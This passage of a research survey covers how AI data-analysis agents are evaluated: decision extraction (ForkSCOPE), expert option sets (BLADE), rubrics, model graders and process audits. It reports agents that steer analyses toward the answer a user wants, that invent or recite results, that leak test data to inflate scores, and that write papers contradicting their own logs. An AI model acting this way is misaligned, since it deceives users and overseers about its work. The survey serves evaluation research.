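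An evaluator can also use the log to check each agent's verdict. The evaluator writes a rule for what counts as support before the runs, then applies it to the agent's full table of estimates and compares the result with the agent's verdict. Such a rule would probably have produced far fewer than 18 verdicts of support for Claude Code when it was ordered to select support, because only about a quarter of its estimates were negative and significant.

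## Finding out which decisions an agent made

The tests for steering compare an agent's results across prompts, so an evaluator can run them without knowing which choices produced each result. Grading an agent's judgement requires a list of those choices, and neither the code nor the report provides a complete one. *Code availability is not enough* (Zhang and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a line of code that keeps only the rows where x is positive. The analyst may have wanted to study a subgroup or to remove values that stand for missing data, and the line looks the same in both cases. A report is more likely to give the reasons, but authors often leave out decisions they consider minor.

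An evaluator can list the decision points in advance and record which option the agent chose in each run, or build the list from the runs themselves.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A fixed list makes runs easy to compare because every run has an entry under the same headings. Miao and colleagues' headings were the seven things their agents were instructed to vary, so most of the agents' choices had a place on the list.

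Bertran and colleagues gave their agents more freedom and afterwards sorted the agents' choices into one list of forks per dataset. The list for the football data had 21 entries. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that 33% of the 1,120 choices extracted from 207 football runs, or nearly two per run, fitted none of them.

Some of the unplaced choices may be harmless. The agents that started from one human team's specification still had to make choices that the team's report left open, and these did not change the conclusion. But an evaluator cannot tell whether a choice mattered without recording it.

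### How ForkSCOPE builds a list from the runs

Balaji and colleagues at Columbia University designed ForkSCOPE to find the forks in a collection of finished analyses without starting from a list of them. Language models make the individual judgements, ordinary programs apply them, and a person settles the doubtful cases.

ForkSCOPE first splits each script by having a model assign every line either to a decision or to a category of non-decision, such as loading a file or drawing a chart. In a football script, for example, the line that drops players without a skin-tone rating belongs to a decision. If the model leaves any line unassigned, the program rejects its answer and has it try again.

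Next, a model divides the written report into separate claims and links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it. A decision with no matching claim is a silent decision. ForkSCOPE also records cases where a claim and the code describe the same step differently.

At this point nearly every decision has its own wording, so the software must merge descriptions of the same action. Two descriptions count as one option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. For example, "Exclude players with no photo rating" and "keep only rows with a skin-tone score" count as one option if they remove the same rows. When it is unclear whether two descriptions match, ForkSCOPE keeps them separate, because a wrong merge would make two analysts appear to agree when they did not.

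Finally, ForkSCOPE groups rival options into forks. For each candidate group, a model judges whether a competent analyst could use both options in the same script. If not, the options are rivals at the same fork; otherwise, they belong to different forks.

In the football data, dropping the players without a rating and filling in their ratings statistically are rival options, because a single model cannot both leave out a player and include him. An analyst can drop those players and also control for position, so those two options are not rivals.

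A careful analyst might drop the unrated players from the main model, then fill in their ratings and refit the model to see whether the result holds. Under a literal reading of the test, this analyst has done both, so the choice would not count as a fork. ForkSCOPE therefore ignores second fits that the analyst declares as robustness checks.

Another rule guards against treating options as rivals when they aren't. If two options occur together in two or more runs, a program separates them without using a model. This could wrongly separate real rivals if an agent searches through many specifications without labeling them as checks, because the rivals would then occur together. Some agents in the football runs were instructed to search this way.

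Merging options can change the forks, and changes to the forks can change the options, so ForkSCOPE repeats both steps until a round changes no more than 2% of the forks, up to a maximum number of rounds.

### What the reports left out

Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' football runs, all carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to the analyses of the 19 human teams from the original study that had deposited a script. From these 223 analyses it extracted 3,946 decisions, about 18 per analysis, and reduced them to 777 options at 317 forks. Most of these forks came up in only a few analyses.

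Not all of these forks are choices between defensible options. ForkSCOPE tests whether options exclude each other, not whether experts would accept them, and Balaji and colleagues mention no filter on the quality of the runs. The auditor that Bertran and colleagues used passed 67% of all their agents' runs, and 82% of those by Sonnet 4.5. Balaji and colleagues write that 86% of these agents' reports passed an AI review, but that figure comes from Miao and colleagues, whose reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses.

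Balaji and colleagues tried to recover the decisions from the reports alone, to measure how much a reader without the code would miss. They recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and about 53% of those in the human teams' code. When a report mentioned a decision, its description matched the code 92% of the time for the AI analysts and 85% for the human teams.

The AI figure is low given that every persona's prompt required the agent to document all its methodological choices. It is higher than the human figure, but this is weak evidence that agents report more fully than people, because only 19 human teams contributed. Zhang and Peng also found that some teams in the football study described their final analysis as edits to an earlier one, which makes the final analysis hard to reconstruct.

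The share of silent decisions was much smaller, at 7–9%. The two measures can differ this much because a vague sentence may be enough to match a decision that the model can already see in the code. "We adjusted for player characteristics" refers to the choice of covariates, but a reader can't tell from it which covariates the analyst used. The 64% figure is more relevant to an evaluator who has only the report.

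### Which forks are common and contested

A fork with five options may still involve little disagreement if nearly everyone takes the same one. Balaji and colleagues therefore calculate the effective number of options. If p₁, p₂, …, pₖ are the shares of analyses that took each option, this number is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

If half of the analyses drop the unrated players and half fill in their ratings, N = 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If 95% drop them and 5% fill in their ratings, N = 1 / (0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.1, so the fork has barely more than one option in practice.

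Balaji and colleagues call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and N is above 1.5. Seventeen of the 317 forks qualify.

The formula treats "never reached this fork" as an option, which makes the second condition easy to meet. If 40% of the analyses reach a fork and all of them do the same thing there, N is still 1 / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.9, so the fork is pivotal. Any fork that between 25% and 78% of the analyses reach will qualify, whatever they do there. This is reasonable for some forks, since leaving outliers in is as much a choice as removing them. But a fork is pivotal because the analyses differed, and some of the analysts may never have considered the alternative.

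ForkSCOPE found many decision points that a typical fixed list would have left out. It recovered at least 91% of a curated list of 11 decision points from Bertran and colleagues. But 60% of the decision points that the most analyses reached had no counterpart on that list, including several that more than half of the analyses reached. Open-ended runs also revealed searches through specifications outside the submitted code and commands that switched off all software warnings. The searches would be especially relevant to an evaluator looking for steering.

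### How well the forks predict the results

If the list captures the choices that matter, the result of an analysis should be predictable from the options it took. Balaji and colleagues fitted a statistical model to some of the analyses and used it to predict the results of the others. They did this with the 17 pivotal forks and with a wider set of 36, which adds some rarer forks. The cross-validated R² is the share of the variance in the unseen results that the model predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

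| Result | R² with 17 pivotal forks | R² with 36 forks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Z-statistic | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Effect size (log odds ratio) | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Width of the confidence interval | 0.05 | 0.04 |

An agent's analytic decisions only partly predict its verdict and barely predict its estimated effect size. Breznau and colleagues had the same difficulty predicting the estimates of human teams.

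Among the 36 forks, the choice of how to estimate standard errors contributed most to predicting verdicts, accounting for about a quarter of the variance that the model explained in the data used to fit it. This is consistent with the two human teams that analyzed the football data, found the same odds ratio and disagreed about its significance. However, a choice that affects standard errors should also affect the width of the confidence interval, which the forks barely predict. Mixed units may be the reason. The prompt called for a difference in risk, not an odds ratio, and mixing the two scales would add noise to the odds ratios and interval widths but not to the Z-statistics or verdicts.

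The predictions do not prove that the choices caused the verdicts. The runs came from five personas, and an agent whose persona favours the hypothesis may both choose favourable standard errors and declare support more readily. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign the choices at random.

Decisions can predict results much better on other data. Miao and colleagues trained a model to predict from an immigration specification's choices whether its estimate would be positive or negative. Given one specification of each, the model would rank the positive one higher 92% of the time. In that dataset, switching between stocks and flows of immigrants often reverses the estimate's sign, whereas most football estimates have the same sign. The task may also have been easier because each agent contributed many similar specifications.

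### Errors in the extraction and how to check for them

A language model may fail to notice that a report omits something. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 models on 92 real mismatches between scientific papers and their code, and the best model found only 46.7% of them. The hardest mismatches to find were steps in the code that the paper omitted. A model can look for each of the paper's steps in the code, but checking in the other direction is harder because code is full of details that no paper needs to mention.

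In a closer check of 20 papers, 88% of the mismatches that GPT-5 reported were real, but it found only about half of those known to exist. The true share of silent decisions may therefore be higher than 7–9%. ForkSCOPE has an easier task, though, because a football script is much shorter than most of the code in that test and the model must account for every line. When Balaji and colleagues replaced Claude Opus with Claude Sonnet as the reader, the share of silent decisions roughly doubled, and they have not established which model was more accurate.

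Grouping the options into forks adds more uncertainty. Balaji and colleagues repeated that step alone ten times on two fixed sets of options and got between about 281 and 317 forks, so the published count is at the top of the range. When they rebuilt the whole list from scratch, the forks that matter most, the 40 that more than ten analyses had reached, all came out the same.

A stable list can still be wrong, so three of the researchers judged samples of the decisions, options and forks without seeing ForkSCOPE's answers. For all 19 pairs of options that both builds had merged, at least two of the three agreed with the merge. They also found that some forks combined separate choices, such as which variables to include in the model and how to transform them. An evaluator who graded such a fork as one decision could mark down a good choice of variables because of a poor transformation. Independent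 raters would make this check stronger.

Another way to check a list of decisions is to rerun the analysis from it. Zhang and Peng had Claude Opus 4.5 turn descriptions of the football teams' methods into lists of decisions, then write new code from those lists. They left out four teams whose models took too long to run. For 19 of the other 25, the new odds ratio was close to the published one. The six larger gaps had several causes:

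- For two teams, the list was correct but the new code rearranged the data wrongly, without triggering an error message.
- One team's text named the referee's country as a covariate, when the team had actually used the player's country.
- One report left it unclear whether two variables entered the model on their own or in interactions.
- One report did not state how the team's software had coded the leagues, which changes what the skin-tone coefficient means.
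- Zhang and Peng could not explain the last gap.

A matching estimate doesn't guarantee a correct list either. In another team's report, the model read a phrase about random effects literally and missed a term that most statisticians would have understood the phrase to include, yet that team was not among the six with large gaps. An evaluator of an AI analyst can make the check stricter because the agent's original code is available. The rerun should match the number of observations and the standard error as well as the estimate, since an analysis with different exclusions or clustering can easily produce nearly the same odds ratio.

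## Grading decisions against choices that experts would defend

A list of an agent's decisions doesn't show whether it chose well. To grade the choices, an evaluator can ask experts which options they would accept at each decision point and give credit for any option they name. This replaces the single right answer of an ordinary benchmark with a set of acceptable ones.

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for open research questions. Its 12 questions, each with a dataset, come from published papers, many-analysts studies and statistics textbooks. They include the football question, whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better results, and what makes chimpanzees efficient at cracking nuts.

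### How experts build the set

Gu and colleagues recruited 11 analysts with an average of six years' experience, seven of them graduate students. The analysts worked on the questions independently and recorded every decision. GPT-4 then suggested further options, and the analysts judged whether its suggestions and each other's decisions were justifiable. They agreed on 75% of the data transformations and 80% of the variables that people had proposed, but unanimously approved fewer than a third of GPT-4's suggestions. They settled the doubtful cases in a final discussion.

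A model's suggestions could bias such a list. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agents' randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices, such as which outcome measure to use. BLADE's analysts had already recorded their own decisions and rejected most of GPT-4's suggestions, so any bias was probably small.

The final set contains 536 decisions at three levels:

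- 118 are conceptual variables, the ideas that an analysis should take into account, such as a player's physique. Each has a role as the outcome, the explanation or a control.
- 246 are transformations, the steps that turn raw columns into usable measures, such as computing body mass index from height and weight.
- 172 are statistical models, meaning a type of model and the variables in it.

The football question alone has 16 variables, 77 transformations and 41 models.

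BLADE tests agents on this set in two ways. In 188 multiple-choice questions, a model picks the most or least justifiable option. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, points out that these questions measure whether a model recognises a good decision, which is separate from carrying out an analysis. In the other task, the agent submits a complete analysis, with a list of variables, code that transforms the data and code that fits a model.

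### Matching code to the set

Two analysts can implement the same decision with very different code, so a grader cannot rely on comparing scripts. For conceptual variables, GPT-4o checks whether the agent's description means the same as an expert's and whether the variable has the same role.

For transformations, GPT-4o splits the agent's code into single steps, such as filtering rows or deriving a column. A program then maps which columns each step uses and changes, and compares this map with the experts' maps in two ways. The strict comparison uses the values in the columns. If the agent's column for average skin tone contains the same numbers as an expert's, every step that led to it counts as a match. The order of the steps doesn't matter if the result is the same, and an agent that goes wrong later keeps the credit for its earlier steps.

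The looser comparison checks only whether the agent applied the same kinds of operation to the same columns, so a cut-off of 0.45 matches one of 0.5. This avoids penalising trivial differences, but it could pass a cut-off that no expert would defend.

For statistical models, GPT-4o first describes the agent's model in words, then compares the description and the variables with the experts'. Two of the researchers checked 615 of GPT-4o's outputs and found that accuracy ranged from 92% for matching models to 97% for describing them. If the errors in these two steps are independent, about one in ten grades for models would be wrong.

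### Precision and coverage

BLADE scores an agent over several runs. If Rᵢ is the set of decisions in run i and G is the experts' set, then

precision = average over runs of |Rᵢ ∩ G| / |Rᵢ|

coverage = |(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ) ∩ G| / |G|

Precision is the share of the agent's decisions that experts would accept. Coverage is the share of the experts' options that the agent uses at least once in k runs, and Gu and colleagues set k to 10. They combine precision and coverage as F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage), which is low if either measure is low.

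Suppose the fork is how to use the two skin-tone ratings of each football player, and the experts endorse four options:

- A: average the two ratings
- B: split the players into a lighter and a darker group
- C: treat each point on the scale as a separate category
- D: keep only the players on whom the raters agree

In ten runs, an agent chooses A five times and B three times. In the other two, it chooses E, an unlisted method that treats both ratings as imperfect measurements of the same skin tone. The agent's precision is 80% (8/10), and its coverage is 50% (2/4).

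If reviewers then decide that E is sound, it joins the list. Precision rises to 10/10 and coverage to 3/5, although the agent has done nothing differently. The change also affects other agents, such as a more conventional one that uses only A and B:

| Agent and list | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, four options listed | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Conventional agent, four options listed | 100% | 50% | 67% |
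| First agent, E added | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Conventional agent, E added | 100% | 40% | 57% |

One missing option can reverse the ranking. Until someone reviews E, the evaluator should report the first agent's precision as a range from 80% to 100%.

### Scores on BLADE

In 2024, the highest F1 was 44.8%, achieved by GPT-4o when it could explore the data step by step in a notebook. The stronger general models did well on the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o's code nearly always ran, but most of the analyses were basic. For statistical models with the right variables, precision was below 35% and coverage below 13%.

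That coverage figure is less bad than it looks, because an agent submits only one model per run and the formula divides by the number of listed models or by ten, whichever is smaller. To get full marks on the football question, an agent would have to fit a different model from the list of 41 in each of ten runs. An agent that fitted the same excellent model every time would score 10%.

Newer agents appear to do much better, but researchers have changed the scoring, so the results are not directly comparable. In *CauProphet*, Wu and Lu (2026) tested three agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The agents' choice of statistical model matched the reference in 67% to 92% of cases, a difference of three questions out of 12. Their variables matched in 83% to 89% of cases, but the values of their transformed data matched in only 37% to 49%. These agents therefore still seem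 to differ most from the experts in how they prepare the data.

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rate agents' analyses from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. With standard statistical software, Codex running GPT-5.3 averaged 8.1 and Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 averaged 6.2. The averages rose to 8.7 and 8.2 when the agents also had regression tools whose printed output is easier for a language model to read.

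This version of the test loses BLADE's main advantage because it compares each agent with a gold-standard analysis instead of a set of options. On a question about gender and mortgage approval, Claude Code's score rose from 5.9 to 7.8. Singh and colleagues link the increase to the new tools revealing a small effect of gender. The grade may therefore depend partly on what the agent found, not only on how it worked.

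Neither study reports coverage, so they don't show how much of the experts' range current agents would find. High scores are also hard to interpret because the questions are old. *BioStudyBench* (2026) makes the general point that a correct answer doesn't show that the agent derived the finding itself if the source study may predate the model's training cutoff. BLADE's questions come from well-known papers and textbooks, and Gu and colleagues published the experts' decisions along with them.

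BLADE also does not grade how an agent interprets its results, so an agent that made only sound choices would get full marks even if it then reported whatever conclusion its user wanted.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a written list of what a good analysis should do or find. In InsightBench, an early benchmark for open-ended analysis, the rubric is a list of reference insights. The benchmark has 100 business datasets, according to the survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025). An agent receives a table and a goal, decides which questions to ask and reports its insights. For each reference insight, a Llama 3 model scores the closest insight in the agent's report, and the agent's grade is the average of these scores.

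Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) criticised this method in *InsightEval* because it does not penalise false insights or credit true ones that are not on the list. They also examined 50 of the tasks and found vague goals, duplicate insights and a reference insight that wrongly described the data as insufficient. Their benchmark adds a precision score and a separate score for valid insights missing from the list. A language model drafts most of its questions and insights, and people check them.

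The original InsightBench is still hard for cheaper models. In *CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026), agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered 49% to 55% of 428 reference insights, as graded by Claude Opus 4.6. Drawing the agents' plans from several prompts raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on questions with fixed answers, but by only 0.3 points on InsightBench. This may be because a table contains many true findings, and extra attempts do little to help an agent pick the ones the benchmark's makers chose.

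Rubrics about procedure suit the football question better than a list of findings, because the experts disagree about the finding itself. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes a benchmark of complete research tasks, each with 8 to 17 scored items that human annotators checked and revised. Some items ask whether the agent tested for statistical significance or ran a sensitivity analysis. Every item has to be necessary for a valid investigation, clear enough to judge from the agent's output, and distinct from the others.

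Requiring each rubric item to be necessary protects defensible alternatives. In the football data, "allows for the number of matches" would qualify, but "controls for position" would not, because an analyst who wants the raw difference should leave position out. However, such a rubric can omit all the forks. An evaluator could include them by wording items more openly, for example "deals with the players who have no skin-tone rating and gives a reason".

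Some benchmarks involve experts in the grading as well. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses expert-based rubrics with 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task and calibrates its model grader with examples of human experts' assessments. Other benchmarks apply broad criteria to every task. In DSAEval, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, two model graders weight reasoning at 30%, code at 30% and results at 40%.

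### How closely model graders match experts

Model graders rank whole reports much as experts do. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts rated 72 research reports by six agents. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the automatic scores was 0.78 to 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. However, the reports were not data analyses, and a correlation across agents of unequal quality can be high even if the grader misjudges many individual items. On single rubric items, the model graders agreed more closely with human-reviewed labels when they gave yes-or-no verdicts than when they chose among three levels.

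*SciVisAgentBench* (2026) is closer to data analysis, since its tasks involve analysing and visualising scientific data. Three model graders correlated strongly with human experts and agreed with each other more than the experts did. The researchers removed outlying human ratings before the comparison, which may have made the models look better. Where experts legitimately differ, an outlying rating may be a minority view that the grader should allow for.

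Consensus among model graders is weak evidence that they are right. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric brought five model graders into closer agreement with each other but not with people. The choice of graders can also affect how many models pass, as *K-Bench* (2026) found when it tested nine models on real scientific requests.

### Options missing from the list

No panel of experts can list every sound option, and the curated list for the football data missed many common decision points. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) notes that BLADE accepts several expert solutions but limits how far an agent can depart from them.

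The best remedy is to have reviewers judge unlisted options as they turn up, without seeing the results, and then rescore every agent with the longer list. *MedInsightBench* (2025) uses a cheaper method for medical data. It counts an unlisted insight as novel if at least two of three models verify it, which could fail if the models make the same mistake. Accepting every unlisted option would be worse, because BLADE's experts approved few of GPT-4's suggestions.

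### Popular options that are wrong

Several experts can also make the same bad choice. In the football study, for example, some teams controlled for goals scored. *RubricAtlas* (2026) builds rubrics from analyses that recur across many expert reports. This guards against one author's quirks but would favour a common mistake over a rare improvement.

BLADE partly avoids this problem by asking experts whether they would defend an option, not whether they chose it. Experts can accept a method that they would not have used. But in the multiple-choice questions, an option counts as justifiable only if all the experts accept it, and as unjustifiable only if most of them reject it. The questions therefore leave out options that some but not most experts reject, where judgement matters most.

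Simulation can settle some of these cases, but not choices that change the estimand, such as whether to control for position. An evaluator can generate data with a known effect and remove any option that regularly fails to recover it, however popular that option is. The same screening is useful before a multiverse analysis.

### Sound options that clash

Two options can each be defensible but make no sense together. In the football data, an analyst can combine all of a player's rows into one, or keep a row for each referee and control for the referee's country. Doing both makes no sense, because each combined row covers many referees. Code that keeps only the first referee's country will run without an error, but the resulting variable is meaningless.

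BLADE's reference set ties each statistical model to one series of transformations. But the grader matches an agent's variables, transformations and model separately, so an agent could earn credit for choices that don't belong together.

Comparing whole specifications with the experts' would prevent this, but a panel can write down only a tiny fraction of the defensible combinations. It is more practical to record which options exclude each other and have a reviewer read the analysis as a whole.

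### Coverage and indecision

An agent can score higher on coverage by being inconsistent. Suppose an agent picks one of the four listed skin-tone options at random in every run. Ten runs cover about 94% of the list on average (1 − 0.75¹⁰), which gives an F1 of about 97%. An agent that always picks the option it can best justify covers 25% of the list and has an F1 of 40%. Yet the second agent is more useful to someone who reads only one report, because the first agent's answer depends on chance.

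Gu and colleagues chose ten runs to imitate a project that commissions ten analysts, where variety is valuable. For a single report, an evaluator should measure coverage within the run by counting the acceptable options the agent names and checking whether it tells the reader which of them would change the conclusion. The agent can then commit to one main analysis without losing marks. Also scoring the precision of the named options would discourage the agent from listing everything it can think of.

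Measuring coverage across runs can even reward steering. Suppose an agent takes option A when the user hopes for an effect and option B when the user doubts it. Over a mix of such prompts, it has 100% precision and 50% coverage, twice the coverage of an agent that always takes A. Every choice is on the experts' list, so the evaluator can detect the steering only by comparing the agent's choices between prompts.

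## Reviewing the whole run for methodological faults

A grader who only compares an agent's decisions with a list of defensible options can miss that the agent reported a number its code never calculated, or searched for the result the user would like best. In process grading, an auditor (a person or a separate model) reads the record of the whole run, including the code, its output, the intermediate results and the attempts the agent dropped, and judges whether the method was sound.

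### An auditor for nearly 5,000 runs

Bertran and colleagues added an auditor because some agents in their pilot runs wrote confident reports about results they had made up, while others repeated the football study's published findings without analysing the data. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and prompted it to act as "reviewer #2" (academic slang for the harshest referee) at a leading journal. For each run, it received the final report and the full transcript, including the agent's commands and their output.

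The auditor scored 13 aspects of each analysis from 0 to 10, and the prompt described what deserved a 0, a 5 and a 10. For the choice of estimand, for example, an analysis scored 0 if it used the wrong one and 10 if it defined the right one precisely. Other aspects included whether the standard errors fitted the design of the study, whether the agent had checked its model's assumptions, and whether its verdict followed from the size and uncertainty of the estimate. The auditor also rated each analysis overall on a four-step scale from "Compliant" to "Noncompliant".

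The auditor had to give 0 for everything if it could not find the results the agent claimed to have produced. This rule covered invented results, as well as recited findings if the agent never ran code that gave the same number.

The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%. These are the percentages it rejected:

| Analyst model | Negative | Standard | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strong confirmation-seeking |
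|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The auditor was harshest on the two personas under which the agent was told to search for support. Its comments on rejected runs often mentioned conclusions that went beyond the evidence and searches through specifications. These comments were largely unprompted, since none of the 12 aspects printed in the paper's appendix covers how the agent chose the model it reported.

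Removing the runs that the audit rejected hardly changed the share of "supported" verdicts under the first three personas. Under the two confirmation-seeking personas, it lowered that share, most of all in the programming trial, and brought the p-values closer to those of the other personas. Some effect of the steering remained in the runs that passed the audit.

### How much steering the auditor could see

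The rejection rates probably overstate how well an auditor would detect steering in ordinary use. The confirmation-seeking prompts instructed agents to use one-sided tests, while the auditor's instructions specified two-sided p-values, so an agent could be marked down for following its prompt. The prompts also openly described the search for a supporting result. Bertran and colleagues do not say whether they removed the persona's instructions from the transcripts. If the auditor could read them, it had an easy clue. A user who only hints at a preferred answer would leave much less evidence.

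The auditor also did much better with some models than with others. It rejected nearly the same share of Haiku's runs under the strong confirmation-seeking persona (32%) as under the standard one (29%). Yet in all four models, the share of verdicts in favour of the hypothesis was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one. Haiku may have searched less aggressively than the other models, or it may have left fewer traces, but these rates alone don't show which.

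Even a fairly strict auditor does little to stop a user who can rerun the analysis. The auditor passed 43% of the strong confirmation-seeking runs. If each run has that chance of passing, a user who orders five has a 94% chance of getting at least one that passes (1 − 0.57⁵). The user can then publish that run with a clean audit and leave out the other four. An audit certificate therefore means little unless it covers every run on the question, including the ones that failed.

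### Review from a summary

Miao and colleagues had their agents' analyses reviewed without the record of the search, as a journal's readers would judge a paper. The reviewer received the research question, a description of the dataset, and a structured summary of the one specification the agent had chosen to report, including the outcome, exposure, sample, control variables, model and method of inference. The reviewer then judged whether the analysis contained a methodological error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate as an answer to the question.

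Claude agents did the analyses, and the AI reviewer was Codex running GPT-5.4, a model from a different company. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and two further rounds of review gave almost the same rate. But another AI agent had already checked each analysis for major errors and repaired its method of inference where necessary, so the pass rate might have been lower without those corrections.

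Miao and colleagues also sampled 40 analyses, ten for each question, with five of those ten for each belief. They showed each analysis to three people with doctoral-level training in statistics, who did not know which belief the agent had held or that an AI had done the work. For 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), at least two of the three reviewers gave a pass. Individual reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, and they often disagreed about which ones to fail.

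The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposed beliefs on any of the four questions. But each belief had only 20 agents per question, so at a pass rate of 86% the margin of error on the difference is about ±22 percentage points, and a moderate difference in quality could have gone unnoticed. Only a large difference could explain the opposed conclusions, though, and those conclusions come from the analyses that passed.

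### What a report cannot show

Suppose two agents submit the same logistic regression on the football data, with position as the only covariate. One planned it before opening the data. The other fitted 100 models and picked this one because it supported the hypothesis most strongly. The two summaries are identical, so a reviewer who sees only the summaries has to give them the same verdict, however expert or strict the reviewer is. Reviewers can detect a bad analysis without seeing the alternatives, but they need to see them to detect that an agent selected a good analysis for its result.

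Access to the run also helps with more ordinary faults. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden methodological failures in two AI research systems. Their audits were 53.7% accurate when the auditor had only the manuscript, and 81.5% accurate when it also had the workflow files. The test set was balanced, so reading the manuscript alone was barely better than guessing.

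A reviewer who can't see the run may also reward good writing. The same paper reports that rewording a submission without changing its content can affect its score. It also reports that, in one set of adversarial tests, AI reviewers in the worst-performing configuration accepted 82% of fabricated submissions.

Stricter screening of individual choices doesn't solve the problem of selection either. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents ran many alternative specifications for published finance papers, and an auditor rated the options used. On average, 24% of all specifications supported the original finding, compared with 23% of those built only from options the auditor rated valid. The two percentages were almost perfectly correlated across papers. Either weak options were not the main source of disagreement, or the auditor's ratings did not separate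 weak options from sound ones. We can't tell which from this experiment because it used only one auditor.

Even a complete log does not include the alternatives that the agent never tried. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents moved toward specifications that suited their beliefs, so an auditor reading a pro-immigration agent's full log would still not see which specification an anti-immigration agent would have fitted next.

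### Rerunning the agent on other data

No record of a single run can rule out forking paths, so an evaluator has to rerun the agent on altered data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a method in which the evaluator draws smaller samples from the dataset and reruns both the agent and its original analysis on each. The evaluator can then estimate how much more likely the agent is to choose that analysis when the result looks favourable, and correct the reported p-value for that tendency.

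An agent may say that it controlled for a football player's position because defenders commit more fouls. If it includes position mostly in the samples where doing so makes the effect significant, the foul rate is probably not its real reason. Agents sometimes warn against p-hacking unprompted, but *Inference after coding agents* argues that such self-correction offers no statistical guarantee, so the method tests their behaviour instead.

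Recall of a published answer needs a similar test. The zero-for-everything rule fails if an agent remembers the football study's result, tries several models and reports the one that comes closest to it. Every number in the report then comes from real code. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) points out that whether an answer came from the data is a question about what would have happened otherwise, and proposes three kinds of edit to the data:

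- An edit that should leave the answer unchanged. In the football data, this could mean putting the rows in a different order.
- An edit that removes the evidence for any answer, such as deleting nearly all the skin-tone ratings.
- An edit that reverses the answer. The evaluator could swap the ratings of dark- and light-skinned players and confirm with a standard analysis that the gap now runs the other way.

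If an agent still finds more red cards for dark-skinned players after the third edit, it is reciting the result from memory. This test needs a reference analysis to establish which answer the edited data support, so it works better for large, clear effects than for questions on which defensible analyses already disagree.

### Good scores from faulty methods

Grading by results can reward faults as well as overlook them, because some faults improve the result. The standard example is data leakage, where a predictive model gets information during development that it would not have when making real predictions. The model then looks more accurate than it will be in use.

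The agents in *LeakBench* (2026) built clinical prediction models and controlled both the choice of variables and the evaluation. An agent with that control can raise its score by repeating well-known leakage errors in clinical prediction, which the usual measure of accuracy doesn't reveal. A hospital that ranked agents by that score could prefer the ones that make these errors.

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the method was sound either. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, requires agents to use only the information available on a given date. Auditors found violations of this rule in 193 of 380 runs with correct results (51%) and in 66% of 520 runs with wrong results. Method and result were only loosely related, and a grader who looked only at results would have given full marks to all 193 runs.

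An auditor who watches the process can sometimes catch leakage in time to fix it. *AdaPRA* (2026) gives examples from data-science competitions in which a reviewing agent checked each attempt against a rubric. In one, involving radar images of icebergs, the score improved by 57% although the model had not changed. The working agent investigated, found a leak and removed it, and the score returned to a plausible level. In another, an agent predicting earthquakes from a continuous seismic signal had assigned moments at random to training and testing, so its model could train on moments just before and after the ones in the test. The remedy was to split the signal into separate periods.

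Some data leaks are more serious than others. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares leaky and clean versions of the same analysis for five kinds of leakage. Duplicate records in the training and test data did the most harm to random forests, which combine many decision trees, while using the test data to help choose variables did more harm to logistic regression. It is therefore more useful for auditors to repair the leak, rerun the analysis and report how much the result changes than to record only whether a leak occurred.

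The football question aims to estimate an effect, so there is no accuracy score to inflate. But a grader can create the same incentive by giving higher marks to clear or significant findings.

### Checking AI-written papers against their own records

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could research open scientific problems and report their work honestly. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions for success. Nine AI agents attempted every task and submitted a paper, code and logs. GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission against two rubrics, one for the scientific goals and one for integrity.

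Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Many had several faults:

| Fault | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the baseline method are misreported | 15 |
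| Results written into the code are presented as computed | 2 |

The three most common faults are all mismatches between the paper and the run, so a reviewer with only the paper would have been very unlikely to find them. Crude fabrication, in the last row, was rare.

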